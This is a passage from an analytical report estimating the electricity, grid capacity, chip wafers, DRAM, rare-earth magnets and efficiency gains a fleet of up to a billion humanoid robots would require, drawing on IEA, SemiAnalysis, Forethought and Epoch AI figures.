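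Sharing robots would save little electricity, because electricity use depends on the total hours they run. Sudhakar and colleagues point out that a billion private cars driven for one hour a day need as much electricity for computing as 100 million shared cars driven for ten. Sharing would mostly save on building the machines and their chips.

None of these totals includes the energy used to make the robots or train their models. Sudhakar and colleagues also left out manufacturing and training for cars, along with sensor power, which the example robot's 300 W includes.

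### Offloading moves the demand

A datacenter may need more power to run a robot's model than a computer on the robot would. The B300 in the DreamZero test draws about 1.4 kW and served seven robots, which comes to 200 W per robot before cooling. That is twice what the example robot's computer draws, and it excludes the 25 W board that stays on the robot.

Energy per action chunk is a fairer way to compare the two chips, because a Thor can't run DreamZero in real time. The B300 uses about 320 joules for each robot's chunk. A Thor running at its full 130 W would use about 390 joules if it took three seconds per chunk, as the rougher of the earlier estimates suggests. The B300 makes the model fast enough to use but saves little energy.

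Offloading can save electricity with a smaller model. About 12 robots could share an A100 running π0.5, which works out to 33 W each at the processor's full power of 400 W. π0.7 with its optional pictures uses far more. The pictures require 1.25 H100s per robot, or 875 W at 700 W per processor, and the main model adds 56 to 294 W.

| Arrangement | On the robot | In the datacenter | A billion robots, per year |
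|---|---|---|---|
| Thor on board | 100 W | none | 580 TWh |
| π0.5, 12 robots to an A100 | 25 W | 33 W | 340 TWh |
| DreamZero, seven robots to a B300 | 25 W | 200 W | 1,310 TWh |
| π0.7 with pictures, on H100s | 25 W | 930 to 1,170 W | 5,600 to 7,000 TWh |

The table covers only computing for a 16-hour day and leaves out cooling and the rest of the server. If these added 50% to the processor's power, DreamZero would need 300 W of datacenter power per robot, as much as the whole example robot draws now.

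Running π0.7 with its image model on H100s for a billion robots would take a fifth to a quarter of the world's present electricity. No one would deploy that many robots with H100s, an already old design, and developers would probably shrink the image model or call it less often. Still, the 100 W allowance for the example robot's computer is a choice about how much intelligence to give the robot, and people in a richer world might choose to give it more.

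Offloading also changes when a fleet uses electricity. A robot can charge its battery at night, when demand is low, but a server has to run the model while the robot is working. A datacenter that serves one region therefore needs enough capacity for the busiest hour, and some of that capacity sits idle at night.

### How fast power supply can grow

A fleet's yearly electricity use can look manageable even when it may be impossible to deliver the power in time. The IEA reports average waits of two to three years for transformers and around five for gas turbines. A new grid connection can take five to ten years in many places.

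Operators of robots with onboard computers would mostly avoid the queue for grid connections. Figure's charger draws 2 kW, about as much as a kettle, so a household can plug one into an ordinary socket. A warehouse with 500 of the example robots would use 100 kW on average, but 1 MW if they all charged at once. It could charge them in turn to avoid paying for a 1 MW connection.

A billion robots that spread their charging evenly over the day would draw 200 gigawatts (GW), about 6% of the world's average demand of 3,300 GW. If they all charged at once, they would draw 2,000 GW. That would never happen, because they would be in different time zones and each would need only 2.4 hours of charging a day. But if a city's robots all finished work at six and plugged in, they could easily overload the local grid, though timers that staggered their charging would prevent most of this.

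Datacenters that serve robots would also have to wait for a grid connection. If each robot needs 200 W of datacenter processors, a million robots working at the same time need 200 megawatts, as much as one very large site. Some developers avoid the wait for the grid by building gas power plants on site, but the IEA calculates that a reliable plant needs 30% to 70% more capacity than the demand it serves. Supplying 200 megawatts would therefore take 260 to 340 megawatts of generators, and the wait for turbines is five years.

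A billion robots offloading their computation to datacenters at once would need 200 GW. According to 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the IEA's November outlook, fewer than 100 large AI datacenter projects add up to 50 GW, about the peak demand of the United Kingdom. The robots would need four times as much. In some of the main growth markets, the planned datacenters would already need more power than the whole local grid now supplies at its peak. At the IEA's figure of $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt for advanced AI datacenters, 200 GW of capacity would cost $8 trillion to $10 trillion, more than double what the IEA expects the world to invest in all datacenters from 2026 to 2030.

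These waits don't set a fixed limit on growth. 金融界 also reports, citing the IEA's satellite tracking of 93 large AI datacenters, that capacity grew tenfold in two years. The starting base was small, and the early projects presumably took the easiest sites, but developers with enough money clearly find ways to avoid the queue.

If the number of robots grew exponentially, their electricity demand could still grow faster than the power supply. If the fleet doubled every 21 months, as Morgan Stanley's forecast requires, the last year before it reached a billion would add about 570 TWh of demand, roughly half of the 1,100 TWh that the world now adds each year for all purposes. If it doubled every year, as Forethought guesses, the last year would add 880 TWh and the next would add 1,750 TWh, well over the world's present yearly growth. Reaching Musk's forecast of 100 million robots by the end of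 2031 would add only about 130 TWh in the final year, even with most of the robots arriving then.

Electricity would therefore start to limit a fast-growing fleet at around a billion robots, slowing its growth but not stopping it. By then the robots might be helping to build power stations.

### How far energy for AI could grow

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a rough research note for Forethought, estimated how much more energy AI chips could eventually use on Earth. They multiplied two factors:

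- AI's share of electricity could grow 100-fold. They put it at 0.1% to 0.3%, because datacenters used 1% to 1.5% of the world's electricity and AI accounted for 10% to 20% of that. A hundredfold increase would bring it to 10% to 30%.
- Solar power on Earth could increase the energy that the economy captures about 3,000-fold.

Together these give a factor of 300,000. Solar power in space could multiply that by another billion if it captured all the sun's output.

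Datacenters already use some of the electricity counted in the first factor. They used 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2025, and the IEA reports that use by AI-focused datacenters grew 50% that year, compared with 17% for all datacenters. The upper end of 30% is a guess about politics as much as engineering, because other electricity users would have to accept it.

The 3,000-fold increase is close to a physical limit. If it refers only to electricity, solar panels with 20% efficiency would have to cover about half the Earth's surface, oceans included, to supply it. If it refers to all the energy people use, those panels couldn't supply it even if they covered the whole planet. Much more efficient panels would have to capture most of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface.

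Robots need far less than that. With no new solar power, 10% to 30% of today's electricity would run 1.6 to 4.9 billion of the example robots. If the supply tripled, the same share would run 5 to 15 billion, or up to nearly two for every person alive.

If world electricity use kept growing at the 3.6% a year that the IEA forecasts until 2030, it would triple in about 31 years and grow 3,000-fold in about 226 years. Davidson and colleagues set aside human constraints and expect that growth could be much faster in a world where AI and robots build more chips, which in turn run more AI.

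## The chips and memory a fleet would need

Very few companies can make the chips that a capable robot needs. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's AI processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. Memory is almost as concentrated. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron took 87% of the revenue from DRAM, the working memory that holds a model while it runs, according to figures in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026).

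### From robots to wafers

Factories make chips on *wafers*, discs of silicon 300 mm across, and then cut them apart. Chiam and colleagues assume that a robot's main chip in 2030 will measure around 400 square millimetres. Dividing the wafer's area by that gives 177 chips, but some of them would hang over the edge. A standard approximation corrects for this, with A for the chip's area and d for the wafer's diameter:

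whole chips ≈ πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A) ≈ 177 − 33 = 144

Some of the 144 chips won't work, because one speck of dust can ruin a chip. The share that works is called the *yield*. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a million robot chips take about ten thousand wafers. That is about 100 working chips per wafer, which implies a yield of about 70%. If defects land at random, the yield is e^(−A × D), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area, so a 70% yield corresponds to about 0.09 defects per square centimetre.

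By this formula, a smaller share of large chips work, because each one is more likely to have a defect. A chip half the size would give about 255 working chips per wafer instead of 100. Nvidia can probably use some of the defective chips. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Announces Expanded Jetson Thor Lineup with Mid-Range T3000 and T2000 Modules* lists four boards built on the same Thor chip. The cheapest uses half as many graphics cores as the most expensive, so a chip with some defective cores could still go into a cheaper robot.

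At 100 chips per wafer, a billion robots need ten million wafers. SEMI (2025), the chip industry's trade association, forecast that factories worldwide could process 1.16 million wafers a month for 7-nanometre and more advanced chips in 2026, or 13.9 million a year. Making chips for a billion robots would take all of that capacity for nearly nine months. If each chip lasts five years, replacing them would take two million wafers a year, or 14% of capacity. Chips for a million robots would take less than 0.1% of one year's capacity.

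Supply would be tighter if robots needed the newest processes. Chiam and colleagues expect the chip after Thor to move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and the one after that to 2 nanometres. By the end of 2026, TSMC should be processing 180,000 wafers a month at 3 nanometres and nearly 100,000 at 2 nanometres, according to TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026). That is about 3.4 million wafers a year, so a billion robots would need three years of TSMC's most advanced output. The two million wafers needed each year for replacements would take 60% of that annual output, or about 40% of the capacity that TrendForce's *TSMC’s 3nm Reportedly to Overtake 5nm as Top Revenue Node in 2H26* (2026) reports for 2028.

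Chiam and colleagues conclude that the robot industry will not run short of wafers until it needs tens of millions of chips a year, which they expect well after 2030. The arithmetic supports their conclusion, since fifty million robots a year, about a thousand times Counterpoint's projection for 2026, would take half a million wafers, or 15% of TSMC's present 3- and 2-nanometre capacity.

Robot makers may still have trouble getting chips before then, because they are small customers in a crowded market. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) reported in June that TSMC could not meet demand for 3-nanometre wafers and planned to raise prices by up to 15%. When wafers are short, Nvidia has good reason to supply datacenters first, because its margins are higher there. Chiam and colleagues put its gross margin in the mid-to-high 70s percent on datacenter processors and in the mid-60s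 on Jetson boards.

A price rise would matter much less to robot makers than a refusal to supply. Assuming a wafer costs roughly $20,000, the silicon in each robot chip costs $200. Doubling that cost would hardly change the price of a humanoid.

### Memory per robot

A billion Thors with 128 gigabytes each would contain 128 exabytes (billion gigabytes) of DRAM. TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025) cites a newspaper estimate that the world will produce about 40 exabytes in 2026 and can increase output by only 10% to 15% a year. At present output, the memory for a billion robots would take more than three years to make, and the processors less than nine months. Replacing the robots every five years would use 64% of present annual DRAM output.

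Chiam and colleagues note that memory per robot has also been growing, doubling with each of the last two Jetson generations from 32 gigabytes to 64 and then 128, and they expect it to keep rising. If it doubles with each new generation, and a generation arrives every three or four years, memory per robot would grow 19% to 26% a year. The world's DRAM output is growing more slowly, so at those rates it could supply fewer robots each year.

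Nvidia moved partly in the other direction in July 2026, when it announced the Jetson T3000, which has 32 gigabytes of memory. The company says that moving to it "helps reduce costs amid high memory prices". At 32 gigabytes each, a billion robots would need 32 exabytes, or about ten months of world memory output, which is roughly the same burden as their processors. Replacements would take 16% of each year's memory output.

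| Fleet | Wafers for processors | Share of 2026 advanced capacity | DRAM at 128 GB each, share of 2026 output | DRAM at 32 GB each, share of 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 0.07% | 0.3% | 0.08% |
| 100 million | 1 million | 7% | 32% | 8% |
| 1 billion | 10 million | 72% | 320% | 80% |

Whether 32 gigabytes is enough depends on the model. At 8 bits per parameter, π0.7 takes up only 5 gigabytes, but DreamZero needed more than 120 in the Berkeley and Microsoft tests. A model with 50 billion parameters would fit only if each parameter took 4 bits, and it would leave 7 gigabytes for everything else.

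Better software can reduce the memory a robot needs. Nvidia, which was promoting its own software tools, says the humanoid makers UBTech and Agile Robots cut their memory use by up to 15 gigabytes, which let them replace 64-gigabyte Orin boards with 32-gigabyte ones. Robot makers had little reason to economise on memory until prices rose, so they can probably save more.

### The DRAM shortage of 2026

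Robots contributed little to the shortage. Most of the new demand comes from datacenters, whose processors use *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of DRAM mounted beside the processor. TrendForce relays an estimate that puts the high-speed memory in AI datacenters at only about 3 exabytes in 2026. But each gigabyte of HBM takes up four times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, so AI would use nearly 20% of all DRAM factory capacity. That leaves less for the low-power DRAM that robots and phones use.

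Han (2026) reported in *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26* that by June the shortage had spread from HBM to almost every kind of memory. DRAM revenue rose 81% in the first quarter, 59.5% in the second and 24.5% in the third, when it reached $192.6 billion, 3.6 times its level at the end of 2025. The increase came mostly from higher prices. Memory shipments grew only modestly in the second quarter because suppliers gave most of their new capacity to servers and had hardly any stock left, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026).

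These figures give a rough price for a robot's memory. A quarter of the year's 40 exabytes is 10 billion gigabytes, so the third quarter's revenue comes to about $19 per gigabyte. At that price, 128 gigabytes would cost almost $2,500 and 32 gigabytes about $600. A robot maker may pay less, because the average includes expensive HBM. But a small buyer may pay more than a cloud company with a long contract.

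Supply will not catch up quickly. Evertiq's *DRAM prices surge* (2026) reports that memory makers were relying on improved processes for most of this year's extra output because new cleanrooms take too long to build. Visible Alpha (2026) says Micron's new American factories are several years from opening. IT之家's *SEMI：2026年全球300mm存储器晶圆厂设备投资首超500亿美元* (2026) reports that SEMI expects the world's memory factories, including those for flash storage, to process 4.1 million wafers a month this year and 4.2 million next year.

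Memory prices are rising more slowly now. Evertiq gives a forecast of a 10% to 15% increase for ordinary DRAM in the fourth quarter, partly because long-term contracts cap the price of nearly half of all purchases and phone and PC makers can't afford much more. Humanoid makers can afford larger increases than phone makers, since $600 of memory is a small part of the cost of a machine that costs tens of thousands of dollars, but they are competing with cloud companies that can also pay more. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecasts that memory will account for 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

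### When sharing saves chips

Robots can each carry a computer or share processors in a datacenter, and if chips are scarce, it matters which option needs fewer. Chiam and colleagues compared a Thor in each robot with a shared datacenter processor. They calculated that sharing takes less silicon above about seven robots per shared processor, and less memory above about five.

The formulas above reproduce the first figure. A B300 consists of two chips, each near the largest size that a chip-printing machine can expose at once, roughly 800 to 850 square millimetres. One wafer yields enough working chips for 14 to 16 B300s, compared with 100 Thors, so the crossover falls at six or seven robots.

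The second is more doubtful. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, so a crossover of five implies that a gigabyte of HBM takes about 2.2 times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of Thor's memory. TrendForce reports a factor of four, which would put the crossover at nine.

That difference matters because the B300 running DreamZero could serve at most seven robots. With seven, sharing uses as much silicon as giving each robot its own chip. It saves over a quarter of the memory by the first ratio but uses over a quarter more by the second. Fewer than seven robots could share the B300 if they had to react quickly, so sharing may save nothing with DreamZero.

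But a Thor can't run DreamZero fast enough to control a robot. Chiam and colleagues put a B300's computing power at fourteen times a Thor's. A B300 takes about seven times as much silicon, so a wafer made into B300s provides roughly twice as much computing power as one made into Thors. If robots need models that take as much computing power as DreamZero, sharing B300s would use less silicon than giving each robot its own chips.

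The case for sharing is stronger with a small VLA. An A100 could serve about 12 robots running π0.5, so a B300, which is several times as fast, would probably serve dozens, well past either crossover. The case is weaker if the robots use the 32-gigabyte T3000, because with a quarter of the memory in each robot, the memory crossover rises from five robots to 20, or from nine to 36.

Short working hours can shift the balance further toward shared processors. The crossovers count only robots working at the same time, but an onboard chip is tied to one robot all day. A home robot that works four hours a day leaves its Thor idle for the other 20. A shared processor could run other households' robots during those hours, although the gain would be smaller if all the households wanted their robots to work at the same time, such as after dinner.

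Chiam and colleagues' firm, SemiAnalysis, sells the chip and memory forecasts behind its charts, so most readers can't check the inputs, and the firm benefits if investors decide they need the data. The silicon crossover is valid without the forecasts because it follows from the sizes of the chips. The memory crossover is less certain because it depends on a ratio whose published estimates range from about two to four.

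### Motors, gears and magnets

Computing may not be the scarcest part of a robot at all. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts the parts for a typical humanoid at $30,000 to $150,000 and divides the cost as follows:

| Parts | Share of parts cost |
|---|---|
| Actuators (motors, gears and their electronics) | 40–60% |
| Sensors | 10–20% |
| Computing and control | 10–15% |
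| Structure | 5–10% |
| Battery | 5–10% |

Doubling the price of computing would raise the cost of a robot's parts by 10% to 15%, compared with 40% to 60% for doubling the price of actuators.

Roland Berger, another consultancy, expects a similar pattern in 2035, after costs have fallen a long way. *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) forecasts that the parts for an advanced humanoid will cost $11,000 that year, including $4,000 for the body's actuators and $1,400 for the hands. No other category, including computing, costs more than $1,950. At the third quarter's average price, 128 gigabytes of memory alone would cost more than that, so the forecast can hold only if memory becomes much cheaper or the robot uses less of it.

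Processors come from factories that already produce large volumes for phones and servers, but some mechanical parts come from small specialist firms. McKinsey singles out strain-wave gears, the compact gearboxes in many humanoid joints, and planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a strong straight push. Both need very precise machining and expensive tools, and new suppliers take a long time to qualify. Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and another 50 in its hands, so a million robots would need 78 million actuators.

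McKinsey considers the lack of a complete, safety-certified robot computer on the market a bigger problem than a shortage of components. The DRAM shortage makes that view look a little optimistic. But a robot maker that can't get 128 gigabytes of memory can usually manage with less, whereas it can't build a useful robot with half the joints.

Magnets could be the tightest limit. Argus Media gives 3.5 to 4 kg of rare-earth magnets per humanoid, and Adamas Intelligence's *First US humanoid pure play IPO readies* gives just over 3 kg. China processes about 90% of the world's supply, and Elon Musk has said magnet shortages affected Optimus production, according to McKinsey.

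Ryan Castilloux, head of the research firm Adamas Intelligence, told S&P Global that ten billion humanoids would require over 100 times the current annual production of these magnets, over ten times that of lithium, and four times that of copper. The table divides those figures by ten and lists them beside the figures for chips.

| Needed for a billion robots | Years of present output |
|---|---|
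| Rare-earth magnets | over 10 |
| DRAM at 128 GB per robot | 3.2 |
| TSMC's 3- and 2-nanometre wafers | 3 |
| Lithium | over 1 |
| DRAM at 32 GB per robot | 0.8 |
| All advanced wafers, 7 nanometres and finer | 0.7 |
| Copper | 0.4 |

By this measure, magnets are at least three times as scarce as memory, but they may be easier to replace. Motors can use weaker magnets or none, though they then weigh more for the same strength, while no other material can replace an advanced chip. Battery supply looks manageable, since makers have twenty-odd years to supply the billion robots Morgan Stanley forecasts.

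For the next few years, mechanical parts will probably limit robot production more than chips will. Roland Berger says most component suppliers are still testing and need at least one or two years to reach mass production. Many hesitate to invest without large orders, which won't come until the parts are cheaper. Replacements also add to demand. Today's advanced hands last less than a year in heavy use, so a robot that lasted five years would need at least five sets.

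### Robots that build robots

All these comparisons start from today's factories. *The Industrial Explosion*, Forethought's research note, examines how fast output could grow once robots could do all the physical work of making robots, including mining the materials and building the factories. More robots would then produce more robots, and a shortage of workers would not slow growth.

Forethought expects physical output to rise even before that, because AI could direct human workers. This would bring average workers and firms closer to the best and draw office workers into manual jobs. Forethought roughly guesses a twofold gain from better workers, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from extra manual workers, which multiply to about ten times today's physical output.

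The estimate that robots might then double in about a year comes from two calculations. In one, Forethought finds that American factories add value each year equal to about half the value of their equipment and buildings. If all that output went into new factories, the stock of equipment and buildings would double in roughly two years. Running factories day and night, with AI managing every machine, might cut this to a year or less.

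The other calculation estimates how long a humanoid would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock at twice the average pace would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes existing factories. Building new ones within months would be far more expensive, and including that expense raises the estimate back to about a year. The authors trust this method less, which is reasonable because wages would be unlikely to stay at $40,000 once robots were plentiful.

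Growth might then speed up, because products usually get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. Based on studies of other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before they cost half as much to make and growth becomes twice as fast. If the first three doublings took a year each and growth became twice as fast after every three doublings, there would be a billion humanoids in less than six years, compared with about 14 if every doubling took a year.

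The note puts the shortest possible doubling time at days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Animals show that something with a brain can copy itself that fast, but they grow from food they find around them and don't need a chip factory. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars are closer comparisons, and each once doubled about every two years.

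Forethought says the process could be slower because people may choose not to automate everything, new factories take a year or two to build, and rushing them is expensive. The calculation of how far growth might speed up also assumes that everything needed to build robots gets cheaper at a similar rate. If one kind of equipment improved more slowly and had no substitute, it would hold back the rest.

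Memory factories could easily be that equipment. In the six-year scenario, the last doubling adds 500 million robots in 23 days. With 128 gigabytes each, they would need 64 exabytes of DRAM, about 25 times what the world now produces in that time. Six years of growth at 15% a year would only slightly more than double output. Even at 32 gigabytes per robot, the factories would fall far short. Robots could help build more factories, but they would have to start several years earlier, because new robots can't work until the factories that make their memory are running.

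## Whether efficiency keeps up with demand

The totals so far are based on today's computers. By 2040 chips will do more work per joule, and better software will get the same result from fewer operations, so a robot could use much less energy to do what it does now. But robot makers could use those gains to run bigger models, and a robot might then use as much energy as before, or more.

### The rule for flat power

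The power that a fleet's computers draw depends on three things:

power = number of robots × FLOP/s per robot ÷ FLOP/J

The total energy used for robots' computing stays flat only if efficiency grows as fast as the number of robots times the computing per robot. To reach the billion humanoids that Morgan Stanley forecasts by 2050, the fleet would have to grow about 49% a year. If the computing per robot also doubled every three years, or grew 26% a year, efficiency would have to grow 87% a year, because 1.486 × 1.26 ≈ 1.87.

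With doubling times, the reciprocals add up:

1 / T(efficiency) = 1 / T(fleet) + 1 / T(computing per robot)

If the fleet doubles every 1.75 years and the computing per robot doubles every three years, efficiency must double about every 1.1 years to keep up with demand. A doubling time of T years means yearly growth of 2^(1/T) − 1.

Keeping total power flat is too strict a test for a young fleet. If all of today's 70,000 or so humanoids had 100 W computers, the computers would draw 7 megawatts in total, and that could grow a hundredfold before it matched the output of one large power station. The test is more useful for a fleet that has stopped growing quickly. If the number of robots rose 3% a year and the computing per robot still doubled every three years, efficiency would need to grow about 30% a year to keep total power flat.

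### How fast chips have improved

Koomey's law is the best-known measurement of how quickly computers become more energy efficient. Up to 2009, their efficiency doubled about every 1.6 years, a rise of 54% a year. Sudhakar and colleagues, who estimated the emissions of self-driving cars, note that chip makers have struggled to keep up that rate, partly because shrinking a transistor no longer cuts its power use as much as it used to.

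They found a slower trend for the cars' own computers. They plotted ten products, some of them announced but not yet on sale, by production date and 8-bit operations per joule. On the fitted line, efficiency doubles every 2.8 years, or grows 28% a year, but production date explains only about half the variation. Treating the ten products as a random sample gives a 95% range of 1.6 to 13 years for the doubling time, so the data are still consistent with Koomey's old rate.

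Epoch AI, a research group that tracks datacenter chips, reported in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) that energy efficiency doubles every two years. Its latest update, from November 2026 in *What you need to know about AI chips*, repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years. The two figures can't both be right, because growth of 40% a year doubles efficiency in 2.1 years, while a doubling time of 2.7 years means growth of 29% a year. Epoch AI's example fits the slower figure better. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020, which is growth of 32% a year.

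| Trend | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Koomey's law, up to 2009 | 1.6 years | 54% |
| Car computers, 8-bit | 2.8 years | 28% |
| AI chips, 2024 analysis | 2 years | 40% |
| AI chips, 2026 update | 2.7 years | 29% |
| A100 to B200 | 2.5 years | 32% |

Recent chips have become roughly 30% more efficient each year. That would just about satisfy the rule for the slow-growing fleet above, but it is far too slow for a fleet that doubles every 21 months.

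All of these trends except Koomey's law describe peak arithmetic speed per watt, so they may overstate efficiency gains for the parts of a robot's model that are limited by memory.

### Gains from smaller number formats

According to Epoch AI, the common number formats for AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and each halving roughly doubles a chip's speed.

Comparing chips at different number formats can make them seem to improve much faster than they do. The threefold gain from the A100 to the B200 is consistent with the two chips' 16-bit speeds. Running a 16-bit model on the A100 and a 4-bit version on the B200 would add another factor of four, for a total gain of twelvefold in four years. That is 86% a year, or a doubling every 1.1 years, and more than half of the improvement comes from the change in format. After 14 years, chips would be about 6,000 times as efficient if the twelvefold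 gain repeated every four years, but only 47 times as efficient if the threefold gain did.

Epoch AI sees little or no room for smaller number formats. The format can be halved at most twice more, from 4 bits to 2 and then to 1, because a 1-bit number can take only two values. Some developers already use 2 bits in part. Grover and colleagues, for example, describe a model on Apple's phones that stores some of its parameters in 2 bits and the rest in 4. Two more halvings would give at most a fourfold gain, equal to about five years of ordinary chip progress, and the robot's movements would lose more precision than they already do at 4 bits.

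### The requirement for self-driving cars

Sudhakar and colleagues also calculated how fast efficiency would have to improve to limit the cars' emissions until 2050. In their high-adoption scenario, self-driving cars have 95% of the market by then and drive 0.9 hours a day, their computing workload doubles every three years, and electricity gets 1.5% cleaner each year. To hold the cars' 2050 emissions at the level of emissions from the world's datacenters in 2018, efficiency would have to double every 1.1 years, which is a gain of 88% a year. A looser target, 1% of all 2019 emissions, would require efficiency to double every 1.4 years.

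Taken literally, the first requirement is impossible to meet with present technology. If efficiency doubled every 1.1 years for 25 years, chips would become seven million times as efficient. *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives a median estimate that today's transistor technology can reach at most about 200 times the efficiency of an H100 for 16-bit numbers.

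The requirement depends heavily on its assumptions, though. For a rough check with milder ones, suppose the workload grows about 320-fold in 25 years, starting from the lightest workload in the study, which would cause twice the 2018 datacenter emissions at 95% adoption. Suppose also that the number of vehicles grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5, the range of forecasts that Sudhakar and colleagues cite, and that every car in 2050 has a new computer. Efficiency then has to rise 750- to 1,260-fold, doubling every 2.4 to 2.6 years. That is only slightly faster than the current trend, although a 750-fold rise would still exceed the median ceiling.

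The difference presumably comes from heavier starting workloads and from old cars. Cars last 12 years in the model, and if efficiency doubled every 1.1 years, a 12-year-old computer would need about 1,900 times as much energy as a new one for the same work, so the oldest cars on the road would cause most of the emissions. Old computers would be a much smaller problem for robots that lasted five years, with chips improving at the present rate, because the oldest would use about 3.4 times as much energy as new ones for the same work.

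### Language models need less computing each year

Software has improved faster than chips, at least for language models. In the Epoch AI article *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

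If energy use fell as fast as the price, one year of this decline would match about ten years of chip progress. But electricity is only a small part of what an AI company pays for computing, and the price also includes the company's profit. Competition, cheaper chips or a company's willingness to sell at a loss can lower the price without saving any energy. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

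Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes in *The Price of Progress*. They found that, for the best-value models, the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They then looked only at open-weight models, which leave little room for large profits because any company can run them, and divided out the falling price of chips. They attributed the remaining fall, about threefold a year, to better software.

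Chips have also become cheaper faster than they have become more efficient. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. Combined with a threefold software gain, that would make AI about 4.5 times cheaper each year. The rest of the 13-fold fall in price would have to come from thinner profits, or from faster software progress than Gundlach and colleagues measured.

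A threefold yearly reduction in the computing needed is still very large, and much of it comes from models doing more with each parameter. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) described this trend in language models and predicted that it would continue for a long time. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that ability per parameter on reasoning tests now doubles every three and a half months, which is nearly an 11-fold increase a year.

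The same work found no such trend for factual knowledge. Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models scored no higher on factual knowledge than older ones of the same size. If facts had become as compressible as reasoning skill, scores should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. A robot that folds laundry needs few facts, but a home robot has to recognise thousands of products and tell which ones are dishwasher-safe. It could look up some of this information over a network, which would use far less data than sending video.

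Small models that run on a personal computer are a closer comparison for robots than the models in datacenters. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) measured how many questions such models answer correctly for each watt of power, and found a 5.3-fold improvement from 2023 to 2025. Per joule, the improvement was 18-fold in 16 months, with a factor of 3.0 from better models and 5.9 from better hardware. The model gain works out to about 2.3-fold a year, a little below the estimate from prices. The hardware gain is far above any of the long-run chip trends, and part of it probably comes from a one-time switch to a different class of machine.

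Some of these savings would also be hard to use in a robot. The best combination in 2025 was GPT-OSS-120B on an Apple laptop chip. That model uses only a small part of its roughly 120 billion parameters for each token, which reduces computation, but the full set has to stay in memory. At 4 bits per parameter, that takes 60 gigabytes, nearly twice the memory on Nvidia's T3000 board.

### Measurements on robot models

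A robot also uses its computing power differently from a chatbot. *From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception* (2026) measured the energy use of nine vision-language models on Nvidia's Thor and Orin boards. When a model writes a long answer about one image, generating the text can use most of the energy. When new images keep arriving, as they do for a robot, processing them uses 92% to 97% of the energy.

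The energy used to process images depended mostly on the efficiency of the vision encoder and only weakly on the size of the model. Energy per image token varied 16-fold between models. One model with 4 billion parameters used more energy per image than another with 8 billion, even though the smaller model turned each image into less than a third as many tokens. A more efficient encoder could therefore save a robot a lot of energy, while getting more ability out of each parameter may save very little.

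Quantisation, which means converting a trained model to a smaller number format, can also save less energy than expected. *LoopQ* (2026) ran quantised robot models on a Thor through ten simulated tasks and measured the energy the whole board used from start to finish. Quantisation never lowered it. The board was also running the simulator, which a real robot doesn't need, and this may have hidden some of the saving. But a real robot's board also does other work, and quantising the model doesn't reduce the energy used for that work.

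The largest savings on robots so far have come from *distillation*, which trains a fast model to imitate a slow one. Grover and colleagues describe OneDP, which learned to produce in one step the movements that the slower model produced by removing noise over many steps. OneDP ran more than 60 times a second on a small computer, compared with about 1.5 times for the slower model. A 40-fold gain equals about 14 years of chip progress at 30% a year. A model that already takes only one step can't gain more speed by removing steps, but most current robot models still take several.

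Choosing a different kind of model can save about as much. *Beyond LLM Serving* compared the energy robot models use per successful task. On an RTX 4090 graphics card, GR00T N1.6 used 186 joules and the video-generating Cosmos-Policy used 2,632, or 14 times as much. On a Thor, GR00T used 73 joules and Cosmos-Policy used over 1,000. If the industry moves from plain VLAs to models that generate video, that could cancel about ten years of chip progress.

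Robot models lack the long-run efficiency data that exist for language models. The measurements suggest that robots can still become at least ten times more efficient, mostly through changes that can each be made only once. They don't show that the computing needed for a given household task will keep falling threefold every year.

### Spending the savings on larger models

When computing gets cheaper, people tend to buy more of it. Economists call this a *rebound*, and in datacenters it has been larger than the original saving. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Chips become 30% to 40% more efficient each year, but the electrical power drawn by each quarter's new chips still grows by a factor of 1.8 to 1.9 a year. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky attributes the growth to much larger models and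 the demand their abilities create.

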